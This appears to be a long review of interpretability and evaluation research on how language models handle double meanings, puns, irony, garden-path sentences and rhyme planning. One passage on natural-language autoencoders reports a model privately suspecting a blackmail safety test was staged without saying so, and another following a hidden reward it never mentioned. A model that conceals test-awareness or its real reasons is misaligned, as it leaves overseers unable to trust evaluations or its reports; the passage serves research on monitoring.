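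Nastase and colleagues also warn against concluding too much from probes. Some attention heads appear to connect verbs with their direct objects, but those heads are affected by how plausible the pairing is. A head that followed a purely grammatical rule would treat "Tyler loves pancakes" and "Pancakes love Tyler" alike.

This is more compatible with the DeepSeek-V3 experiment than it may seem, because grammar and meaning can share the same hidden states and still be changed separately, as latitude and longitude can on a map. The disagreement is about how independent grammar is. Acevedo and colleagues think their results could point to the independence of syntax as a general property of language, in machines as well as people. The small difference in circuit overlap and the heads that respond to plausibility are evidence against strict independence, but the survival of grammar without meaning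 supports a weaker form of it. A better test would change the grammar average while a model is writing and check whether only the grammar of its text changes. Brinkmann and colleagues came close to this when they changed the tense of a model's translations with one shared feature.

### How much detail survives

A hidden state can't preserve every detail of a text equally well, and people don't either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The shorter version is easier to store and reason with, but it loses the breed and the colour.

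The paper compares how models and people make this trade-off when they group things into concepts. It finds that models form broad categories, such as birds or furniture, much as people do. But they compress more and preserve less of the finer structure, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper measures distances between lists of numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that these don't capture everything about how people form and use concepts. A model could also recover a distinction from context that its stored version of a word lacks. Still, double meanings often depend on such details. A scented candle is a normal present, for example, and a model that recorded only "present" would lose the detail the complaint is about.

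### Turning hidden states into text

An ordinary probe tests only for the property its designer chose, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers have begun to translate hidden states into ordinary language to find out what else they contain. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's hidden states. The training data pairs hidden states with questions and answers, so someone first has to decide which answers are correct.

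Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a hidden state $h$ into a written description, and the other uses only the description to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to good estimates. The score is

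$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After some initial training on summaries of text, the pair scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code the two copies could have developed, such as one based on sentence order.

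The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims like this stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

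Invented names are easy to catch by checking the original text, but a description of something the model never wrote down is harder to check. In one safety test, a Claude model had the chance to blackmail an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its hidden states included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such suspicions appeared for 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and in under 1% of the ordinary conversations it checked.

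Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes applies here too. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it might recognise a test from the subject matter even if the original model hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of suspicion when they made the scenarios more realistic, but realism would make a test harder for either model to recognise.

Their intervention is more convincing. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its hidden states did. The researchers then edited the descriptions, replacing "reward" with "penalty" for even numbers. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token. The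 model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't tell the model to write an odd number, so it probably changed the model's representation of the situation.

The method takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens for every hidden state. The Jacobian lens takes less, using one linear map per layer to list the words for concepts that a hidden state contains. Researchers build each map by averaging the effects of small changes to hidden states over many tokens, some of which add a lot of noise. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that groups similar hidden states and gives little weight to the noisy groups. In their preliminary tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

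Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, built up from its parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses tools that turn hidden states into text for some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

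## Whether models keep two readings of the same words

An airline clerk asks a photon, a particle of light, whether it has any luggage. "No," it says, "I'm travelling light." The reader has to take "light" in two senses at once to get the joke. "Sam put down the bat" also has two senses, but the writer meant only one, and the next sentence will probably show which.

A model might give some weight to two readings in both cases, which makes them easy to confuse. Call the readings $A$ and $B$. If the text hasn't yet decided between them and they are equally likely, then

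$$P(A) = P(B) = \tfrac12, \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = 0 .$$

In a pun, the probability that both readings are intended is close to 1. In the joke about a photon that has no bags because it is traveling light, the missing bags don't make the other sense of "light" less likely. But when only one reading of "bat" is intended, learning that Sam is a baseball player makes it less likely that his bat is an animal. Experiments on models' hidden states have mostly studied text of this kind, before the context settles which reading is meant.

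### How context separates word senses

"Lamb" can mean an animal or a meal, and attention has to bring in information from other words to settle which. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how this happens in the Pythia models. It used sentence pairs like "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how closely related the two uses of the shared word were. The distance between a model's two hidden states at that word explained 15% of the variation in those ratings in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, 52% in one with 410 million and 60% in one with 6.9 billion. The figure for human raters was 64%.

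In the 14-million-parameter model, two attention heads gave "marinated" a high weight when updating "lamb". One of them attended mostly to the previous word, since in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended to "of". The 410-million-parameter model had heads that attended to the informative word even when it was further away or a different part of speech.

Disabling the two heads in the small model lowered the explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads made a difference of only about 0.1 points, and none in the layer that matched people best. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads have overlapping functions. They also leave open whether the disabled heads have anything to do with ambiguity, since those heads might treat an unambiguous phrase like "marinated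 pork" the same way.

Distances between hidden states can also be misleading, because two senses of a word can look fairly similar by this measure and still lead to very different continuations. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the same word in two contexts in three models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, the typical distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42, but the next-word predictions differed most at the end.

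Whether the distances reflect word senses is less clear. One of Scott and colleagues' pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The informative words come after "bank", so any difference in its hidden state must come from the words before it, which have little to do with rivers or money. They found much smaller distances when they reordered the words of a sentence, but a better control would use the same sense of "bank" in two unrelated sentences.

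Without context that indicates which sense is meant, a model may favour the more common one. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models on text in which "structalade" replaced half the uses of both "structure" and "marmalade". In a sentence without clues to the meaning, the model's hidden state was closer to the state for whichever word was more frequent. When the sentence went on to mention marmalade, the hidden state moved towards that sense in the middle layers. The state for "papango", which replaced "mango" and "papaya", did not move in this way. The model may not have needed to distinguish between the fruits, or they may have been too similar for the test to detect that it had.

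### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

Whole sentences can be ambiguous too. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, meaning it leads readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. Most people first think the man hunted the deer, but "ran" needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the mistake.

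In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) cut off ambiguous sentences just before the word or punctuation mark that settles the reading, as in "After the politician signed the bill". The bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Using sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, they found object features that favoured the comma and subject features that favoured "was". When they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted features for the ends of clauses to match, "was" became the more likely continuation, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

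On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active in the unaltered sentences, so features for both readings must have been active together in at least some of them. Probes for sentence structure also assigned some probability to both readings. Other features also affected the prediction, including some that responded to single words such as "the", which has no obvious connection with either reading.

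Hanna and Mueller then asked a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. The model got 71% to 83% of such questions right, depending on the type of sentence. But it used almost none of the features that had influenced its predictions as it read the sentence, and many of those it did use simply favoured "Yes" or "No". Hanna and Mueller conclude that models represent ambiguities, but that it is unclear whether models recognise them. They point out that humour and politeness depend on recognising ambiguity.

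The choice of tool affects which readings researchers can find. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that ordinary sparse autoencoders treat each token too separately. Their alternative splits a hidden state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They tried it on 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, and on 50 controls like "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable part, the similarities between subject, verb and object were nearly the same for both kinds of sentence. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, these similarities varied a lot, and grouping the words by similarity suggested the misleading reading.

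Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that the predictable part reflects the correct structure. That may be right, but their method builds this part from the preceding context, so it changes slowly from word to word. It might look the same in both kinds of sentence because it is insensitive to the grammatical difference. They didn't intervene on these sentences, though doing so could have helped decide between the two explanations.

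### A trace of the abandoned reading

The word "ran" rules out the reading in which the man hunted the deer. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested whether that reading still affects what comes next, using 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The test is based on a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after reading a version of the sentence with a comma.

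Ding measured the same tendency in models by comparing two ways to continue after the first sentence:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby}) .$$

Both strings contain the same words, and a higher $L$ means a stronger preference for the nurse washing the baby. But a garden-path sentence might raise $L$ just because it lacks a comma or because it contains a verb like "hunted". Ding therefore used four versions of the first sentence:

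| | No comma | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Verb that can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb that can't | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Only the top left sentence invites the wrong reading. The residue of that reading is

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}}),$$

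where the commas inside the second bracket mark the versions with a comma. If the missing comma had the same effect after both verbs, it would cancel within the first bracket. An effect of the verb that didn't depend on the comma would cancel between the two brackets.

The residue averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units), which means the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of the nurse washing the baby. This average covers the 22 models included in all the main comparisons, and the residue was positive in every one. For comparison, Ding used "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", in which the man does hunt the deer. The residue was 76% as large as that sentence's effect, so ruling out a reading removed only about a quarter of its influence.

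The exact size of the residue depends on the sentences. Ding chose the formula after looking at results from two models, so sentences held back until the analysis was settled are a fairer test. The median residue was 0.36 nats for those sentences and 1.05 nats for a third set.

Two further controls test simpler explanations. A model might have learned from the first sentence that this writer leaves out commas. The first control used sentences like "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks the comma but where "they" can't be an object. The comparison still gave a residue of 0.47 nats, so about two thirds of the effect requires a noun that could have been the object. The model might also have copied the pattern of "hunted the deer". The second control put those words in "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer can't be the object, and the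 effect was typically 12% as large. However, it was 45% as large in Llama 3.1 70B and over half as large in two Qwen models, so much of the effect in those models may come from the string of words itself.

The effect also appeared in text the models wrote. In 12 models, completions with an object became 5 percentage points more common after the same corrections for comma and verb. But the simpler comparison from the human study gave the opposite result in most of the Llama and Qwen models, because they had also started writing garden-path sentences. Ding calls this adaptation to the resolved reading. A more surprising "ran" generally made models less likely to predict an object in a later sentence of the same kind, so one sentence can leave two traces with opposite effects.

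### Why the old reading remains available

When the model processes "the deer", everything so far fits the reading in which the man hunts it. The hidden states there are the same as in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", because the preceding tokens are the same. The later word "ran" cannot change those states. The model can encode the corrected reading from "ran" onward, but when it reaches "the nurse washed", attention can use both the old states and the new ones.

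That makes the residue possible, but the model could still have relied only on the newer states. Ding tested this on nine models using activation patching. Replacing the states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject, left an average of 37% of the residue. About 1% remained in the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters, but 71% remained in one 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left all of the residue on average and nearly doubled it in the two largest models, presumably because those states carry the opposing adaptation.

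The states from the comma version might have carried information about the comma as well as the deer's role. Ding repeated the test in seven models with states from "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods", which has no comma. More than half of the residue again disappeared in each model. A linear probe could tell from these states whether the noun was an object or a subject, with 96% to 99% accuracy. But moving the states along the probe's direction reduced the residue more than random changes in only three of seven models. The models seem to use information about the noun's role, but the probe's direction captures only part of what they use.

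Something similar happens with plain corrections. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave Thursday more weight than they did when the first sentence was about a dinner. In most of them, this influence reached the answer through later tokens rather than directly from the first sentence.

These results don't show that the model treats both readings as true. Like people, models often answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, but they were no more likely to do so for sentences that left a larger residue. The residue shows that an earlier reading can last long enough for a punchline to use it, but a pun also needs the second reading to count as part of the message.

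### A test for intended double meaning

No published study seems to test directly whether a model's hidden states represent both meanings of a pun as intended. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) comes close, using word representations from RoBERTa to study misdirection in "dad jokes". But misdirection can work by replacing one reading with another, as a garden-path sentence does. In *Jokes Aside*, De Ponte (2026) compared puns with pairs of serious sentences, one for each meaning, and tried to predict how funny people found the puns. The predictions were poor, and the comparisons used models that summarise a whole text as one list of numbers, so the results can't show whether a model that writes text keeps the meanings separate.

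Researchers could test this directly by training one probe for each sense of "light" on ordinary sentences, then applying both after the photon answers "No, I'm travelling light". The words "photon" and "luggage" might produce high readings on both probes even without a pun, so the probes should give a different result when the photon instead answers "No, I'm travelling without bags".

A response to a word's spelling could also be mistaken for a response to both of its meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that units in a model often respond to a word form such as "bank" whatever it means, and that 18% to 36% of sparse autoencoder features mix senses. A feature that is active for both senses of "light" may therefore only be detecting the word. Puns on words that sound alike but are spelled differently avoid this problem. When a glazier tells a hospital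 patient "I've come to feel your pane", the word "pain" never appears. Evidence that a model represents "pain" here would still need a control, because the hospital setting also suggests it.

The test would also have to distinguish a pun from an ambiguous sentence with only one intended meaning. Strengthening one sense of "bat" in a model's hidden states should weaken the other, because Sam put down only one kind of bat. In the photon joke, strengthening one sense of "light" should leave the other intact. Removing either sense of "light" should make the model less likely to predict that the clerk groans, while removing an unrelated feature should not. The researchers would need to compare this with other jokes in the same question-and-answer form, in case the form alone leads the model to predict a groan.

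"You shouldn't have", said about the scented candle, needs a slightly different test because its two messages share one literal meaning. A model that treats the remark as ambiguous should predict either that the giver is pleased or that the friend notices a complaint, but not both, while a model that represents both messages as intended should predict both reactions in the same scene. In the second case, removing the complaint from the model's hidden states should change what the friend does and leave the giver just as pleased.

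## How well models interpret puns, irony and ambiguous sentences

"Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "dragon" and "drag on", which sound nearly the same. The rest of the sentence supports both, because dragons live in fairy tales and long stories drag on. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) describes a pun by the word that appears, the word it brings to mind, and a sense for each. In the photon joke, both words are "light", so only the senses differ.

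A pun fails if any of these parts is missing. "Long tax forms have a tendency to dragon" gives the reader no reason to think of a monster. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern" still suggests a monster, since a wyvern is a kind of dragon, but "wyvern" doesn't sound like "drag on". Altered sentences like these show whether a model's answer depends on the parts that make a pun work.

### Puns with a part missing

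Zangari and Marcuzzo tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models' accuracy averaged 83% across all prompts on an established collection of English puns and non-puns. But some of these puns can be identified by their phrasing alone. Of the 173 test sentences that follow one of six stock patterns, such as "Old ... never die, they just ...", 171 are puns. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on part of the collection, it reached an F1 score of 92.5 on the rest, almost level with GPT-4o's best score of 93.0. On newly collected puns, each paired with a version rewritten to remove the wordplay, RoBERTa scored 64.0, below the 66.7 that a program would get by labeling every sentence a pun.

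Zangari and Marcuzzo then built two harder tests. PunnyPattern contains equal numbers of puns and non-puns that follow the stock patterns. One non-pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic"; in the pun, the life became a joke. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 71%. PunBreak contains 200 puns, each ruined in four ways by replacing the pun word, and average accuracy on it was 42%. They report these falls as 15% and 50%, which are relative to the original 83% and not percentage points.

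The table gives the share of PunBreak sentences that two of the models classified correctly, each with its best prompt:

| Long fairy tales have a tendency to ... | Replacement | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dragon | none (real pun) | 92.8% | 99.8% |
| wyvern | synonym of the pun word | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| prolong | synonym of the hidden words | 58.7% | 35.3% |
| brag gone | nonsense with a similar sound | 32.5% | 10.5% |
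| tick | random word | 57.5% | 41.8% |

GPT-4o was right on 99.0% of unrelated sentences with no pun, and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.7%. Both have trouble mostly with sentences that resemble puns.

However, the average of 42% exaggerates the change. Real puns make up 58% of the original test but only 18% of PunBreak, so a model that tends to answer "pun" loses far more marks on PunBreak even if it behaves the same way on both tests. The scoring also assumes that people would reject every ruined version, which seems right for "tick" but less certain for "brag gone", where a reader can still hear "drag on".

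### What the wrong explanations contain

In some prompts, models also had to name the two words behind the pun. Only three of the seven models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, named more than 70% of these words. This figure counts words rather than puns, so a model could reach 70% by always finding the visible word and finding the hidden one 40% of the time. When both words are the same, as in "travelling light", naming that word gives full marks, even if the model has missed one of its meanings.

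Five native English speakers then examined 80 explanations from each of these three models, all for ruined puns that the model had accepted. In 66 of GPT-4o's explanations, the context didn't support one of the proposed meanings. In 50, the two words neither looked nor sounded alike. Only 9 gave a word a meaning it doesn't have. DeepSeek-R1 made the same kinds of mistake less often, in 50, 27 and 8 cases. These counts depend on fairly subjective judgements. In a pilot, the annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

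One model invented a second meaning for "wyvern", explaining it as a pun on "wizen" (to shrivel), although the words don't sound alike and nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling. Researchers had removed "the wurst" from another pun, leaving "German sausage jokes are just the sausage", but GPT-4o still named "the wurst" as the hidden word. Its answer recovered the original joke, perhaps from memory, without noting that the edited sentence no longer makes it. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models often repair a pun in this way and then judge the repaired version.

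### Unable to tell, or too ready to say yes?

A model that accepts most ruined puns may be unable to distinguish them from real ones, or it may be able to but have a strong bias towards answering "pun". *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a good way to separate these explanations, using captioned pictures. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". In a false version, the couple are apples and the caption changes to match, so the pun on "pair" is gone. Other false versions replace the pun word with a plain description of the second meaning. The test has 445 puns and 890 non-puns.

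When asked whether each picture was a pun, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from autumn 2025, accepted 93% to 99% of the real puns but also 62% to 90% of the false ones. That wording biases models towards answering "pun", so the researchers also asked whether each picture was *not* a pun. With sound-alike puns, GPT-5.1 then accepted 42% of the false ones, down from 62%, and still accepted 91% of the real ones. LLaVA, an older open model, accepted 4% of false puns instead of 98%, but its acceptance of real ones also fell, from 97% to 5%.

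Psychologists separate ability from bias with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of real puns that the model accepts and $F$ is the share of false ones. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that can't tell real from false has $H = F$ and a $d'$ of 0, however often it answers "pun". For Xu and colleagues' sound-alike puns, the results are:

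| Model | Task | Real puns accepted | False puns accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes or no | 93.3% | 62.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | explain | 79.4% | 9.0% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes or no | 97.9% | 73.2% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | explain | 96.9% | 31.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes or no | 97.4% | 86.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | explain | 96.9% | 64.7% | 1.5 |
| LLaVA v1.6 | yes or no | 96.9% | 97.7% | −0.1 |
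| LLaVA v1.6 | explain | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.0 |

LLaVA shows no measurable ability to distinguish real puns from false ones, and accepts nearly all or nearly none of them depending on the task. The three newer models can tell them apart, although a strong bias hides much of that ability in the yes-or-no task. Bias can't fully explain the results, because $d'$ rises by 0.7 to 1.0 when the models are asked for an explanation, and it would stay about the same if the request only made them more cautious. Having to name the two words and their senses probably forces the models to check that they are there.

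The newer models can also identify the second meaning in most cases. In the explanation task, GPT-5.1 named the hidden word for 89% of the sound-alike puns it accepted as puns. Bias can even lead models to make up the link between the words. For example, one explanation of a false pun relied on a supposed similarity in sound between "banana" and "soul".

The bias towards answering "pun" isn't universal. *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten audio models on 4,434 clips, some with synthetic voices and some from a pun contest. Most of the models missed many of the puns, though GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the exceptions. The question mentioned both "pun" and "non-pun", which may have made the models less inclined to say yes. They also had to recognise the spoken words, which added to the difficulty. They could usually say roughly where in a clip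 the pun was, but were much worse at giving the exact word.

*KoWit-24* (Baranov, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,700 headlines from the Russian business daily *Kommersant*, about half of them with wordplay. Many alter a familiar phrase, as a *Guardian* headline did when it turned the Bond title *Licence to Kill* into "License to stroll" for a story about Pierce Brosnan walking off the path at Yellowstone. Mistral NeMo, a small open model, answered "no" for every headline when tested on detecting wordplay. When asked to interpret the wordplay, it identified the original phrase or name in 24% of cases, so its yes-or-no answers understated what it could recognise.

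GPT-4o had the opposite bias. It detected 88% of the wordplay, but only 65% of the headlines it flagged actually contained any. It identified the reference in 48% of cases. Many references depend on knowing Russian films, books and sayings. The three annotators, who also co-wrote the study, often disagreed before they discussed the headlines (average kappa 0.42), so a perfect score on this test may not mean much.

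Many of the false alarms, especially in newer models, occur because the models are quick to see wordplay, even where there is none. Yes-or-no questions measure this tendency more than they measure understanding. Models also still often miss a second meaning that depends on sound or a cultural reference.

### Nonsense with a point

In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the term "nonsense with depth" for lines such as "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." Buying the merchandise contradicts the anti-capitalism the speaker admires, and the remark mocks people who treat politics as a fashion. The researchers collected more than 1,200 such lines from social media in English, Mandarin, Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean, and mixed them with proverbs, quotations and plain nonsense.

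One study tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on lines with layered meaning. The models had to detect these lines, label their techniques, write out the implied point, and choose the right explanation from five. DeepSeek-V3 did best on most measures. It detected the lines with 81.7% accuracy and chose the right explanation 86.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's written explanations 3.59 out of 5 on average. Labelling the techniques was harder, and DeepSeek-V3's F1 score was 55.3.

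Even the weakest model chose the right explanation 77% of the time, so Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that models consistently fail to grasp the layered meaning of these texts. Their best evidence is a harder version of the multiple-choice task, which adds "none of the above". Scores there ranged from 1.7% to 26.8%, with DeepSeek-V3 at 15.5%, but random guessing among six options gives 17%. A model that scores 1.7% must strongly prefer the wrong kind of answer, either by always choosing "none of the above" or by always avoiding it, which is more than a failure to understand the text. Qwen3's results support this reading. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, its accuracy rose only from 81.0% to 83.9% on the easy version but from 6.0% to 45.8% on the hard one. Its handling of the extra option seems to have improved much more than its comprehension did.

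The labels are also debatable. In Chinese folklore, Meng Po gives the dead a soup that makes them forget their lives. In one line, she announces, "Those who have forgotten their names, please follow me." DeepSeek-V3 classed this as a joke that depends on cultural knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku classed it as a paradox, because people who have forgotten their names can't know that she means them. Both labels are reasonable, and Wang and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed about other lines in much the same way.

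### Irony and the theory of conversation

Leslie asks Jane who the man with her last night was, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable here. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such replies by assuming that speakers cooperate. Listeners expect them to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as needed. When a remark obviously breaks one of these rules, listeners look for a meaning that would make it cooperative after all, which in this case is that Jane doesn't want to talk about the man.

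Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested whether adding a summary of this theory to the prompt helps. In March 2025 they gave six models 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and evasive replies. GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it answered directly, 87.7% when told to think step by step, and 94.0% with the summary. On irony, its scores were 69%, 86% and 92%. With the summary, GPT-4o scored above the human average overall and matched it on irony. A summary of Relevance Theory, a later account in which listeners look for the interpretation most worth the effort, worked almost as well, at 93.5%.

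Any impressive-sounding theory might have the same effect, so Sato and colleagues invented one in which the meaning of a remark depends on how far apart the speakers stand. Models given a summary of it scored 86.9%, no better than with step-by-step thinking. Naming the invented theory without explaining it raised the score to 90.0%, and doing the same with Grice's theory gave 90.2%. So the content of Grice's theory helps, but its name alone helps about as much as the name of a made-up theory.

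The gain on irony, from 86% to 92%, is based on few examples. The original set has 25 ironic stories, so the 125 irony questions are probably the same stories with the options in different orders, and the gain would then amount to one or two stories. GPT-4o got one story wrong with every prompt the researchers tried. In it, a teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in the entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The right answer is that the pupil is not very clever. Sato and colleagues reasonably suggest that people might want more context too.

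Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, use the same story. A small Mistral model gave a probability of 0.99 to the answer that the pupil is smart. Their method makes the model consider explicitly whether a remark is literal or ironic:

$$P(m \mid c, u) = \sum_{r} P(m \mid c, u, r)\, P(r \mid c, u).$$

Here $m$ is the meaning, $c$ is the story, $u$ is the remark, and $r$ is either "literal" or "ironic". Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to "clever" if "really sharp" is literal and to "not clever" if it is ironic. The probability of "not clever" is then the probability that the remark is ironic.

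On 25 ironic stories, the method raised the average probability of the right meaning from 0.48 to above 0.8. On 25 matching stories where the speaker was sincere, the best version of the method lowered it from 0.95 to 0.77. This drop occurred because the model gave irony an average probability of 0.88 in the ironic stories but gave a literal reading only 0.55 in the sincere ones. It could work out what an ironic remark would mean, but once the prompt raised the possibility of irony, it also interpreted sincere remarks as ironic. A model with this bias would interpret "You shouldn't have" as a complaint even if the speaker loved scented candles. This is much the same mistake as accepting a ruined pun, although these were small models from 2024 and larger ones may judge sincerity better.

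### Giving both readings of a sentence

"Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled or a plaster cast removed. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) presents 30 new sentences, each with two possible grammatical structures, and a later version tests four models on them. The models had to say whether each sentence was ambiguous and then draw a syntax tree for each reading. Three linguistics students graded the trees.

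All four models called the Eliza sentence ambiguous, but only o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, drew both syntax trees correctly. One tree treats "her cast" as a noun phrase, and the other treats "her" as the subject of "cast out". Across the study's grammar tasks, o1-preview also drew trees far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1. Beguš and colleagues suggest that its written reasoning made the difference. The reasoning probably helped, but the models differ in other ways too.

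Every sentence in this part of the test was ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got the first question right every time. The trees are more useful evidence because the model has to identify the two readings. Drawing them also takes skill with a technical notation, so a wrong tree doesn't prove that a model has missed a reading. GPT-3.5's two trees for the Eliza sentence roughly matched the two readings, but both labelled "her cast" or "her cast out" as a noun phrase.

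## How models choose a word that must fit both rhyme and sense

Suppose a model has to finish a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line should end in a word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense there. The model could improvise, writing the line one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, settling on "rabbit" before it starts the line and choosing the other words to lead up to it.

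Improvising works better than one might expect. Suppose each word that would make sense at the end of the line has a 2% chance of rhyming. If 20 words would make sense there, the chance that at least one of them rhymes is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\% .$$

If 100 words would make sense at the end of a line, the chance that at least one of them rhymes is 87%, and many lines allow that many. A good couplet is therefore weak evidence that a model planned it, so researchers have had to look for planning in the model's hidden states.

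### Rabbit, habit and green

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the newline token ending the first line of a couplet, before the model had written any of the second. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with one path through it handling the rhyme, another handling the sense, and the two meeting at the last word.

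When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, removing the comparison with "like". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises two further results from the same work. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

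Sound helps to select the candidate words, since "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". The "green" result suggests that once a word is chosen, the model builds a line around it whether or not it rhymes. This isn't certain, because a strong edit might also override a later check on the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, using their method for turning hidden states into text. The method's description of the model's state at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in that description, and applied the edit to the state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

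### Choosing the rhyme at the last word

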